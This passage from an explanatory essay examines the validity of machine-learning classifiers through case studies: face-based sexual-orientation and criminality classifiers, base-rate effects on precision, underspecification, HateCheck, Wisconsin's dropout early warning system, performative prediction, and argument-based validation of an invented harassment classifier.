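Kosinski and Wang answered their critics in *Author Note*, last updated in March 2022. They say that their purpose was to warn gay people about a threat to their privacy, and they deny that the study was about the origins of sexual orientation. However, one stated goal of the published paper was to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", according to Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*.

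Kosinski and Wang still defend the role of face shape. They cite the outline result, maps showing that the classifier responded more to the face than to the background, and a test on Facebook photographs in which the classifier did about as well. The Facebook test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gelman and colleagues note that the men in it had "liked" at least two pages such as "I love being gay", so they were probably happy for others to know they were gay and may have presented themselves accordingly. People also choose their own pictures on both websites.

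They also argue that the results fit prenatal hormone theory, which they think makes the classifier more credible. Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories make the evidence less likely, and the camera-angle account predicts the same narrow jaws and large foreheads. Tests for which the two accounts predict different results would help.

| Test | If face shape produces the score | If presentation produces the score |
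|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs from the same dating site | High score | High score |
| Photographs that friends chose and posted | Little change | Lower score |
| One photographer, fixed pose and lighting, no makeup or glasses | Little change | Close to chance |
| Many people photographed in both styles | Same prediction for both pictures | Prediction follows the style |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite evidence from human judges on the second and third tests. In one early study, people identified gay men from Facebook photographs with about 58% accuracy, which fell to 52% when friends had posted the pictures. They say people do no better than chance under well-controlled conditions. Kosinski and Wang dispute this and say that people have judged standardised laboratory photographs about as well as dating photographs. An algorithm might detect what people can't, so someone would have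 to run the third test with a classifier, on volunteers recruited in the same way whatever their orientation. A high score would be good evidence for a difference in face shape, but showing that hormones caused the difference would require measuring hormones.

Kosinski and Wang's best point is that the privacy threat remains even if every cue comes from grooming or fashion. Someone who wants to expose gay people doesn't care why a classifier works, but the classifier still has to work on the people they are looking for, who may take care to look like everybody else.

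### How 90% becomes 27%

It also has to work when few of the people in the photographs are gay. Gelman and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Let p be the share of people who are gay, α the share of gay people whom the classifier correctly flags, and β the share of straight people whom it correctly passes. The chance that a flagged person is gay is:

pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

If 4% of a population of 10,000 is gay, 400 people are gay and 9,600 are straight. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of each group flags 360 of the gay people and 960 of the straight people as gay, so only 360 of the 1,320 flagged people, or 27%, are gay.

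A test set with equal numbers of gay and straight people hides the fact that most people flagged in the realistic population would be straight. In a test set of 5,000 gay and 5,000 straight people, the same classifier would flag 4,500 gay people and 500 straight people, so 90% of those flagged would be gay. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it does not depend on how rare each group is. For more than half of the people flagged in the realistic population to be gay, the classifier would have to correctly classify more than 96% of straight people.

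Kosinski and Wang reply that a user can raise the threshold. They consider 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. If 4% of the men were gay instead of 7%, precision in the top 30 would fall from 77% to about 65%, still far above the 27% in the other example.

So the classifier can still be a threat even though few people are gay. Because they are few, its user must either wrongly label many straight people as gay or miss most gay people. The 30 men ranked most likely to be gay include only a third of the 70 gay men. The calculation also assumes five photographs of every man and the same error rates as on a dating site. Gelman and colleagues suggest adding a third category, "unsure", so that the classifier does not have to label everyone as gay or straight.

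### Photographs of criminals

In late 2016, two computer scientists in China, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They reported that an algorithm could use identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other men with nearly 90% accuracy.

Police supplied the photographs of criminals, while Wu and Zhang collected the others from the internet. A man usually chooses a pleasant-looking portrait for a company's website, but he seldom gets to choose his photograph in a police file. Critics argued that the algorithm might have learned to detect a slight smile. Wu and Zhang said the features that set criminals apart included the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and a smile changes both. *Calling Bullshit*, an online course in sceptical reasoning, uses face classifiers of this kind to teach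 how biased input can produce misleading results.

Suppose that 90% of the men in the photographs from the internet smile slightly and only 10% of those in the photographs from police files do. A smile detector would then be 90% accurate on both the training and the held-out photographs, but it would still be useless for comparing two men in the same passport queue.

A fairer test would use photographs that one government office took of all the men before any of them had a criminal record. That would remove the difference in sources, though a conviction would still be an imperfect proxy for crime.

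### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the criminality study, the classifier probably scored well by relying on the wrong feature. A test can also fail to distinguish between a classifier that relies on the right feature and one that does not. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the model's starting values. The models had nearly equal scores on held-out data but differed on less familiar inputs, such as distorted pictures or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

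The discussion site could have this problem without anyone noticing. Suppose that 20 of its 2,000 test comments quote abuse to report or condemn it, as in "he called me worthless, please ban him". Classifier A responds mainly to abusive words and misclassifies 18 of these comments. Classifier B takes account of who is abusing whom and misclassifies only two. On the other 1,980 comments, A makes 182 errors and B makes 198, so both classifiers have an overall accuracy of 90%.

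| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 20 comments that quote abuse | 18 | 2 |
| Errors on the other 1,980 comments | 182 | 198 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if 30% of comments quoted abuse | 67% | 90% |

The last row could describe a support forum for people who have been harassed. Classifier A would keep flagging their descriptions of the harassment. The forum's engineers would have no reason to prefer B if they looked only at the score. The same training program might have produced either classifier, depending on the random seed.

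Röttger and co-authors built HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, to expose particular weaknesses that a single score on held-out data conceals. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, macro F1 rose from about 74% with logistic regression to 88% with BERT. But a gain on that dataset, where two people wrote most of the hateful tweets, doesn't show which part of the task BERT had learned to do better.

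HateCheck has 29 functional tests, each checking how a classifier handles one kind of sentence. Röttger and co-authors chose them after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organisations. They wrote short examples for each test and had annotators confirm the labels. Some examples negate a hateful statement, and others quote one to object to it, so a classifier that only reacts to certain words will fail them. The researchers tested academic models and two popular commercial ones, and found critical weaknesses in models that had seemed accurate.

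For the discussion site, 100 invented comments that quote abuse would be enough to tell the two classifiers apart. A would get about 90 wrong and B about ten. Finding 100 real ones by random sampling would mean labelling about 10,000 comments, because only 1% of comments quote abuse. The engineers could also write pairs that differ in one respect, such as "you are worthless" and "he said I am worthless", and check whether the output changes when it should.

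A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Getting 90 of these invented comments wrong shows that a classifier has a problem with quotations. Getting them all right doesn't rule out other problems that nobody thought to test, and real comments are often messier than invented ones. The tests also become less useful if developers train on them, because a classifier can learn the style of the examples.

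### When a prediction is enough

Many useful predictions come without an explanation. The site could use its classifier to decide which comments its moderators read first, and it might not matter if the mention of a politician moved a comment up the queue. A person would read the comment before the site took any action against its author, and a mistake would waste about a minute. The moderators' decisions would give the site new labels, so it would soon notice if the shortcut stopped working in the comments they read. It would also have to check some random comments from the bottom of the queue, or it might never discover the harassment in the cooking threads.

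With automatic bans, however, a member would lose an account for something that merely tends to accompany harassment. Prediction is also a poor guide to prevention. If the site closed its political threads because they predict harassment, the same people might continue harassing others elsewhere. A company that wants to sell the classifier to other sites also needs some idea of why it works, because the same correlations may not hold there.

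Some philosophers describe machine learning as a way of predicting without theory. Srećković, Berber and Filipović, for example, hold that its models rest on data instead of assumptions about how the phenomenon works. Andrews (2025) replies in *The Immortal Science of ML* that this is impossible, because every inference from observed cases to new ones relies on some assumption about what the two have in common. A related mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorems, shows that if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over those patterns.

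Andrews supports this with two cases. The first is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers used knowledge of biology throughout. They gave it related proteins from other species, because parts of a protein that change together in evolution are often in contact. They designed the training penalty to discourage shapes that chemical bonds do not allow.

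The second case is a popular method for studying which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers compress data with a huge number of dimensions into a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters. Supporters value the method because it seems to need few prior assumptions. Chari and Pachter tested it in 2021 on data whose structure they already knew. The picture obscured the real structure and showed groups that did not exist.

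Theory isn't the only difference between AlphaFold and research that looks for clusters. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with protein shapes that other scientists had measured in experiments, while researchers who look for clusters usually have no right answers to check against. Part of AlphaFold's credibility therefore comes from testing on unseen cases, as a held-out split does. Andrews also counts any knowledge or concept of the subject as theory, which makes it easy to show that nobody works without it. A defender of pure prediction could accept that everyone relies on theory in this sense and still say that a user doesn't need to know why a classifier works.

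The site's owner needs to know when the classifier will stop working. The owner can rely on the moderators' queue next month if whatever the classifier responds to stays connected with harassment. To judge whether a new rule, a new group of members or an election is likely to break that connection, the owner needs at least a rough idea of what the classifier responds to.

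## Whether the classifier serves the people concerned

Even if all four premises hold and the invented discussion site's classifier tracks harassment, the site's members could end up worse off or resent how the site treats them. The other half of social validity is whether the people concerned accept the classifier's goals, the procedures around it and its effects.

### The articles that nobody was supposed to want

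Developers often set a classifier's goal without noticing, by choosing which errors to reduce. Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy* describes how a team at Northeastern University did this with a news classifier. The team built it for Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy organisation that tracks criminal charges related to pregnancy, pregnancy loss and birth. Every week the software sends the organisation articles that the classifier scores above 0.5, and staff mark each one as relevant or not.

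The first version went into use in November 2024, and about 40% of the articles it returned were irrelevant. The developers call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of the returned articles rather than of all irrelevant ones, which makes it one minus precision. They thought this was barely better than chance, but that depends on how rare relevant articles are. If one candidate in 20 was relevant, a list that was 60% relevant would have 12 times the share of relevant articles expected in a random selection.

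The developers first retrained the classifier on the labels staff had supplied, because their original training data lacked words such as "midwives", which were common in real coverage. Retraining cut the false positive rate from 55% to 10%, though it is 12% in their table of results. They don't explain why the starting figure was 55% here and 40% before. They then compared this simple model, which works from word frequencies, with larger ones designed to represent the meaning of a text.

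| Model tested by Data Culture Group | False positive rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, retrained | 12% | 1× |
| Sentence-BERT | 9% | 18× |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 7% | 31× |
| MPNet | 7% | 105× |
| mxbai-embed-large | 23% | 353× |

After discussing the results with Pregnancy Justice, the developers decided that a gain of at most five points did not justify the extra computing and carbon emissions. The emissions are a weak reason because they are small in absolute terms. The table lists more than 100 milligrams of carbon dioxide for the slowest model, and a person breathes out 100 milligrams in about 15 seconds. A small organisation might reasonably care more about the running time.

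Finally, the developers considered raising the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8, which would remove more irrelevant articles but also lose some relevant ones. When the developers explained this, staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policy debates and criminal justice helped them understand the context of their cases. The developers had been building a filter, but staff also wanted a way to discover things. The labels were not the problem, since staff had marked such articles as irrelevant themselves.

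One case is enough to show that fewer false positives don't always serve users better, but it can't show how often this happens. The account comes from the developers, who don't report how many irrelevant articles staff used. They don't report recall either, although a missed prosecution may matter far more than a wasted minute. Whether users prefer fewer false positives also depends on who bears the consequences of an error. Pregnancy Justice staff lose a little reading time to a false positive, whereas a member of the discussion site could lose their comment.

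Developers can get evidence about goals by interviewing users and watching them work, preferably before choosing a measure. Here they could add a third label, "useful background", and record which of those articles staff save or cite. That would show whether staff use the extra articles as much as they say.

### A score that students had not heard of

Evaluating a classifier's procedures requires evidence from the people it classifies, who are often not its users. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a score from 0 to 100 for each middle school student, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. The score estimated the student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, family income and race.

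Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students in the state, learned of the system only when a reporter contacted them. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), both object to the use of race. Newton says the words "high risk" discourage students who are already struggling, and Townsend would rather the state used such data to improve schools in high-risk areas. Two students found by a journalist can't represent everyone with a score, but a proper survey should cover the issues in their account, such as whether students know about the score and what they think it means.

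They also write that the predictions were wrong nearly three quarters of the time. That figure can only describe the high-risk label, since most students in the state were labelled low risk and nearly all of them graduated. Almost 70% of students labelled high risk also graduated on time. The label marked a real difference in risk, but a student or teacher who took it as a forecast of dropping out would usually have been wrong.

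An acceptable procedure also gives people a reason they can discuss. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, that is, reasons that people broadly accept as plausible grounds for action. "You missed 25 days of school" is such a reason, and the student can correct it if the record is wrong. A score that combines absences with race and 40 other variables is much harder to respond to.

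Whether people should accept a procedure can depend on its effects. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes the US legal standard that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts would seem to be such an interest, but Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told García Mathewson that there could be a civil rights violation if no demonstrable benefit offset the stigma.

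### What the Wisconsin scores achieved

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for that benefit in nearly a decade of state data. They had eighth-grade risk scores and later graduation records for about 215,000 students. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, and on-time graduation was 97% in the low-risk group, 83% in the moderate group and just under 70% in the high-risk group. The scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating on time but put students in roughly the right order, which matters more for deciding whom to help first.

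The ranking was less fair between groups. Among students with a true 80% chance of graduating, White students scored around 35 and non-White students closer to 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk. Townsend and Newton report that errors were more common for Black and Hispanic students. Both findings can be true, because the system labelled these students high risk more often overall and so could raise more false alarms among them.

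Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped students by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Simply comparing students who had the label with those who did not wouldn't show this, because the labeled students were already in more trouble. The system added a margin, usually about 3 points, to each score and gave the high-risk label if the total was below 78.5. A student with a total of 78.4 got that label and one with 78.6 got "moderate", though they were otherwise nearly alike. A sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff is therefore probably an effect of the label.

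Among 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). So the label may have done nothing or a lot of good, since a five-point gain is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also can't show how the label affected students far below the cutoff, who may have needed help most.

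It is also hard to know what the label led schools to do. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did.

Experiments elsewhere have not settled the matter. In a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of the schools to adopt an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no other effects. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure fell as well. Neither result is about graduation, which would have taken longer to observe.

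### Why knowing the school was nearly enough

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 held-out students. Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-based model ranked as most at risk.

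The full model was better at finding future dropouts. In a grade of about 65,000 students, 11% is 7,150 students. About 2,790 of the students in the full model's group would not graduate on time, roughly 500 more than in the other group. But suppose that help raises the chance of graduating by five points for anyone whose chance is not already close to 100%. Helping either group would then produce about 360 extra graduates, so the full model's better predictions would not increase the number.

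This conclusion depends on the help working equally well in both groups. It might work better for the students in greatest difficulty, which would favour individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues suspect the reverse, because the school-based group had better attendance and test scores and so was closer to graduating. School-based targeting also misses struggling students in successful districts, though schools there have more staff time for each of them.

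The main advantage of targeting schools rather than individual students is that it allows other kinds of help, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state hardly needs an algorithm to find them. The pattern arises because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it holds in places such as New York City.

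The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system on October 12, 2023, and told districts to rely on local data while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students.

### Predictions that change what they predict

If the Wisconsin system worked as intended, schools would help the students it identified as high-risk to graduate, which would make those predictions less accurate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

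In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 students as high-risk. Before any students had labels, 40 in 100 similar students dropped out. One group of schools responds to the label with tutoring, while in another group, teachers stop trying to help the labeled students because they expect them to fail.

| | Dropouts per 100 students | Share of high-risk labels that come true |
|---|---|---|
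| Held-out past students | 40 | 40% |
| Labelled students who get tutoring | 20 | 20% |
| Labelled students whose teachers give up | 60 | 60% |

The classifier appears less accurate when its labels keep 20 students in school and more accurate when they drive 20 out. A test split of past data can't show either effect because those students had no labels for their teachers to act on. Making the held-out set larger or splitting it by date would not help. New data from labelled students would show how many drop out, but the developers would still need comparable students without labels to tell what effect the labels had.

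Retraining on the new data can make things worse. If tutoring brings dropouts down to 20 in 100, a new model may rate such students as fairly low-risk. The schools then stop tutoring them, and 40 in 100 drop out again. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give a medical example. An algorithm rated asthma patients as having a low risk of returning to hospital, but their risk was low because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care.

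The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought the problem invalidated economic forecasts, because any authoritative forecast would change what people did. Later scholars replied that a forecaster can allow for this reaction. If outcomes change continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people respond to it.

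But a forecast can come true and still serve people badly. Suppose that when teachers hear "20% risk", they offer enough support that 20% of students drop out, whereas when they hear "60%", they give up and 60% drop out. Both predictions are accurate, and the students are much better off with the first. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that developers can always efficiently find well-calibrated predictions in such settings, but warns that these may not be desirable.

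*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment. For example, doctors might withhold a demanding treatment from patients predicted to die soon. Some of them would have benefited from it, and their early deaths then make the predictions look correct. The paper also proves that a model well calibrated before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has not changed anything. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and discard a helpful one.

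### The case against deciding people's futures by prediction

Wang and colleagues object to a whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They call this predictive optimization. The definition would cover a classifier that suspended members because they were likely to become abusive, but not one that flags an abusive comment, because the comment already exists.

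Wang and colleagues object mainly that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that. A court that sets higher bail for a risky defendant can make reoffending more likely. Their other objections concern unsuitable proxies, data from the wrong population, unequal errors between groups, and people who change their behaviour to get a better score. They also argue that people must be able to contest decisions, and that providing explanations and staff to review appeals uses up much of the money automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge.

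There are also limits to how well anyone can predict a person's life. Garip (2020) discusses a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict life outcomes on held-out data. Even the best entries did little better than a simple regression with a few inputs chosen by experts. Wisconsin's scores show that some outcomes are easier to predict, at least well enough to rank people.

Kleinberg and co-authors argue that many decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that few social problems are like this. They found none in their survey where the best response was clear without knowing its effects.

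That survey began with 387 reports, articles and web pages, and ended with eight systems, including COMPAS and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven of their objections in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. The justification can be weaker for small decisions, such as who sees a holiday advertisement, but must be stronger where people have no choice or stand to lose their freedom.

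Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the burden of proof better than a general verdict. They chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random, and many of the entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which they attribute largely to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. A list of a system's flaws also doesn't show that whatever it replaces would do less harm. Judges and social workers make predictions too, usually without recording them. Wang and colleagues suggest replacements, such as simple published categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, but these need testing as well.

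Child protection provides a counterexample. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether workers could see an algorithm's output when deciding which families to investigate. Access to the output reduced child injuries by 29% and reduced the surveillance of Black children. Workers paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm emphasised, instead of simply following the score. At any given level of predicted risk, they directed investigations towards children at greater risk of harm. A held-out test of the algorithm alone would not have shown this benefit. The trial is the kind of justification that Wang and colleagues want developers to provide, and it shows that at least some can provide it.

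### When users are mistaken or disagree

Users can like a classifier that does not work. Moderators, for example, might praise one that halves their workload by missing half of the abuse. Behaviour analysts have long had a similar worry about Wolf's approach. ABAI's *Why Is Survey Research in Behavior Analysis So God Awful Bad* (2025) quotes an older argument that getting an impotent man to say he is cured has little value, because what matters is what he can do.

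It is also a mistake to rely on a measured change without asking the people concerned. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a woman who tells her therapist that she feels unappreciated. The therapist gets her husband to compliment her three times as often, but only she can say whether she now feels appreciated. People's opinions are therefore good evidence of whether an outcome is worth having, but weak evidence of whether the classifier caused it.

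A randomised trial can answer the causal part. The discussion site could switch the classifier on in a random half of its sections and compare how many members in each half report abuse or leave. It should randomise sections rather than individual members, because removing one comment affects everyone who would have read it. Wisconsin could have run a similar trial. About 1,250 students with the high-risk label and 1,250 comparable students without it would have given an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 70% to 75%. The system labelled roughly 7,000 students high risk in each grade every year, so one year's students would have been enough, though the state would have had to wait four years for the result.

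A pilot is smaller and answers more practical questions. A pilot in a few Wisconsin schools could have shown within months whether counsellors knew what to do with a high-risk label. But a pilot is too small to measure rare harms, and it may go better than a full launch because the volunteers are enthusiastic.

Neither a trial nor a pilot can show whose interests should count for more. Suppose the site surveys 2,000 members, 100 of whom are regular targets of abuse. If 90% of the others accept the classifier but only 20% of the targets do, overall acceptance is still 86.5%. The site should therefore report each group separately. It should also ask members for their reasons, since a member who harasses people may object to the classifier because it works.

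Consultation is most useful while the site can still change its plans. Targets of harassment may want faster removal while other members fear losing harmless comments, and the site might satisfy both by hiding flagged comments only from members who choose the filter. If no such option exists, somebody has to choose between the two groups' preferences and give a reason. People also need to know the error rates to give a meaningful opinion. A member who has heard only that the classifier is "90% accurate" may accept automatic deletion, then change their mind on learning that most flagged comments can be harmless when harassment is rare.

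## Building and judging the case for a claim about society

Like that member, readers of machine-learning papers often get a score and a sentence about what the system could do for society, with little to connect the two. Several research teams have read large samples of papers to find out how common this is.

### What papers report

*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) describes a close reading of 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Seventy-nine of them presented generalisation as a strength, but usually in a narrow sense, such as doing about as well on the test data as on the training data. Papers that tested on several datasets typically did not explain why those datasets were chosen or whether to expect the same result on others. A reader might take "generalises well" to mean that a method works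 in the world, when the paper supports only the narrower claim.

Only 28 of the 100 papers connected their work to a need in society. Of those, 16 merely stated the connection, nine gave some justification for it, and three (about 11%) justified it rigorously. That percentage is rough, and papers specifically about harassment or mental health might do better. The other 72 papers may not have needed to make the connection, since a paper about a faster way to train models may make no claim about society. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), by Tianqi Kou, also concludes that papers rarely justify their social claims, but it relies on the same 100 papers, so it isn't independent evidence.

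For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers on language and computer vision from conferences held between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model, and 175 of those took at least some of their test data from the same distribution as the training data. Only 53 used test data from a different distribution. Thirty-one reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or something similar. Papers rarely broke results down by group.

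Many of these papers compared training methods, and for that purpose a test on similar data is reasonable. Hutchinson and colleagues worry about developers who copy the practice when they decide whether to put a model to use. The owner of the invented discussion site wants to know how a harassment classifier would affect members, moderators and the site's rules. Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions that together shrink this question to an accuracy figure:

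1. Only the consequences of using the classifier matter, so nobody asks how the annotation firm treated its workers.
2. Comments, outputs and labels are enough to describe the site, so the evaluation ignores how moderators respond to flags.
3. Once the classifier has produced its outputs, the comments themselves no longer matter, so nobody looks at which ones it got wrong.
4. Effects on different people can be turned into numbers and averaged.
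5. All errors are equally bad.
6. The test comments resemble those the site will receive.

An evaluation can drop one of these assumptions and keep the rest. For example, testing on a later month addresses the sixth assumption, but a deleted plea for help still counts the same as a missed insult.

Language models have brought a new kind of benchmark, meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of these benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The 53% is probably generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their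 design better captured what users want. Reviewers also had to make judgement calls. On 46 papers that two of them read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, call the difference between what researchers promise in papers and what their methods deliver the claim–reality gap. They focus on social claims, meaning statements about a method's possible social benefits or what it would enable people to do. Researchers usually support such claims with performance scores alone. Their examples include Wang and Kosinski's paper on faces and sexual orientation, and two papers that described face recognition as nearly as good as human judgement or convenient for many uses. They contrast these with the case of Robert Williams, whom US police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

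The arrest shows how much harm a single error can do, but Kou and colleagues do not connect it to the systems in those two papers. They also do not count how often social claims fail. Their argument is about what researchers owe their readers, and the evidence that social claims often lack support comes from audits like the ones above. As an exception, they mention the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence Conference, which has sought deployed systems with measurable benefits for more than three decades and whose papers typically offer more varied evidence. This suggests that researchers can produce such evidence when a conference asks for it.

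### Kane's four steps

Schools have had a similar problem for much longer. If a pupil gets 70% in an algebra exam, the school might conclude that she knows algebra, that she will cope with calculus, or that she belongs in the advanced class. Each conclusion needs further support, and it differs from one to the next. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, shares Messick's view of validity and asks for an explicit argument behind each conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this approach to machine learning and summarise it in a formula:

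M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A the additional assumptions and I the inference. The measurement and the assumptions must together imply the inference. Building and checking such an argument takes four steps:

1. State exactly what you want to infer from the score, including the concepts involved and the people or data it covers.
2. List the conditions that would make the inference valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. This can include results for subgroups, other studies and theory.
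4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

Kane compares the argument to a bridge with several spans, where one failed span can make the whole bridge useless. Researchers should therefore work on the weakest condition first. Suppose the site's owner is 95% sure of three conditions and 50% sure of a fourth, and the doubts are independent. The chance that all four hold is 43%. Removing all doubt about one of the strong conditions raises this only to 45%, while becoming 80% sure of the weak one raises it to 69%. Real doubts seldom come with exact numbers, but for the same reason, buying another 100,000 labels from the same firm would help little if nobody has checked the first 10,000.

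### Five inferences

Many ambitious claims combine the same few inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five, with conditions that are sufficient for each:

1. **Generalisation** goes from a model's score on a test set to its expected score on more data of the same kind. It needs the three sampling conditions behind any held-out test.
2. **Extrapolation** goes from one dataset to other relevant ones. Performance must hold up across related problems and data, and the score on one measure must be informative about the score on others.
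3. **Conceptualisation** goes from datasets to a task in general, such as detecting harassment. The prediction problem must capture the task, the data must represent its categories, and the measure must reflect what it means to do the task well.
4. **Predictability** goes from the best score so far to the best that any model could achieve. The models must be diverse, the dataset large enough, and the features must include everything relevant.
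5. **Decision** goes from performance on the task to acting on the model's outputs in a certain way. The decision rule must reflect the costs and benefits, be fair across groups, and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules.

A claim needs only some of these. The site needs the first three to say that the classifier detects harassment. It needs the fourth only to claim that nobody could build a better classifier, and the fifth before it deletes anything.

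The conditions about measures are easy to overlook. If only 1% of next month's comments are harassment, the classifier's precision drops to about 12%, but its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, so someone who knew only the accuracy would think the classifier had improved.

The measure used in ImageNet's official contest had a different problem. A model could name five categories for each photograph and got full credit if the recorded label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could label a photograph of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get a perfect score. Another model could name five things that plausibly fit the picture, such as a similar breed and the street sign behind the dog, and be marked wrong. They cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. They therefore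 narrow the claim from how often a model is right to which models are better.

The list includes no condition on where the labels come from, so a classifier tested on datasets that share a bias could appear to meet the conditions for extrapolation. For the third inference, the site should therefore also require that people outside the firm label some of the comments.

### The case for the harassment classifier

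Suppose the site has now run the main checks. On a fresh batch of 2,000 comments drawn like the original test set, the classifier again matches 90% of the firm's labels. On a random sample from the next month, it has the 12% precision just described. A panel reads the whole exchange around each of 300 test comments and agrees with the classifier on 240 of them. A new version of the classifier that also reads the preceding messages matches 93% of the firm's labels. The site has not yet run a trial of automatic deletion.

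| Claim | Condition to check | Evidence that would count | Finding that would defeat it | Wording the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: "It is 90% accurate." | The test comments are unseen and fairly sampled | A fresh batch that nobody has used for decisions | Much lower accuracy on the fresh batch | "It matches about 90% of our firm's labels on comments drawn like the test set." |
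| Extrapolation: "It works just as well across the site." | Performance holds for new months, authors and sections | Random samples and grouped splits | Far more false alarms among ordinary comments | "In a random sample of next month's comments, about one flag in eight matched a harassment label." |
| Conceptualisation: "It detects harassment." | The labels record harassment | A better-informed panel, outside annotators, Coston's test | Errors that the firm and classifier share, such as misreading a dialect | "It agreed with our panel on 80% of 300 test comments, give or take 4.5 points." |
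| Predictability: "No classifier could do better." | The classifier sees all the relevant information | Many kinds of model, with and without the conversation | A higher score once the model sees more context | "This was our best result from the text of single comments." |
| Decision: "We should delete what it flags." | Deletion does more good than harm and is fair | A randomised trial, error rates by group, members' opinions | Targets of abuse lose more harmless comments than others do | "Moderators may use the flags to decide what to read first." |

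The claims in the last column are less impressive than "detects harassment", but another team could check most of them. One claim can also fail without undermining the others. If the site decides against automatic deletion, the classifier still matches 90% of the firm's labels. Even a classifier that always agreed with the panel could be a bad basis for deletion, for example if members would rather hide comments themselves.

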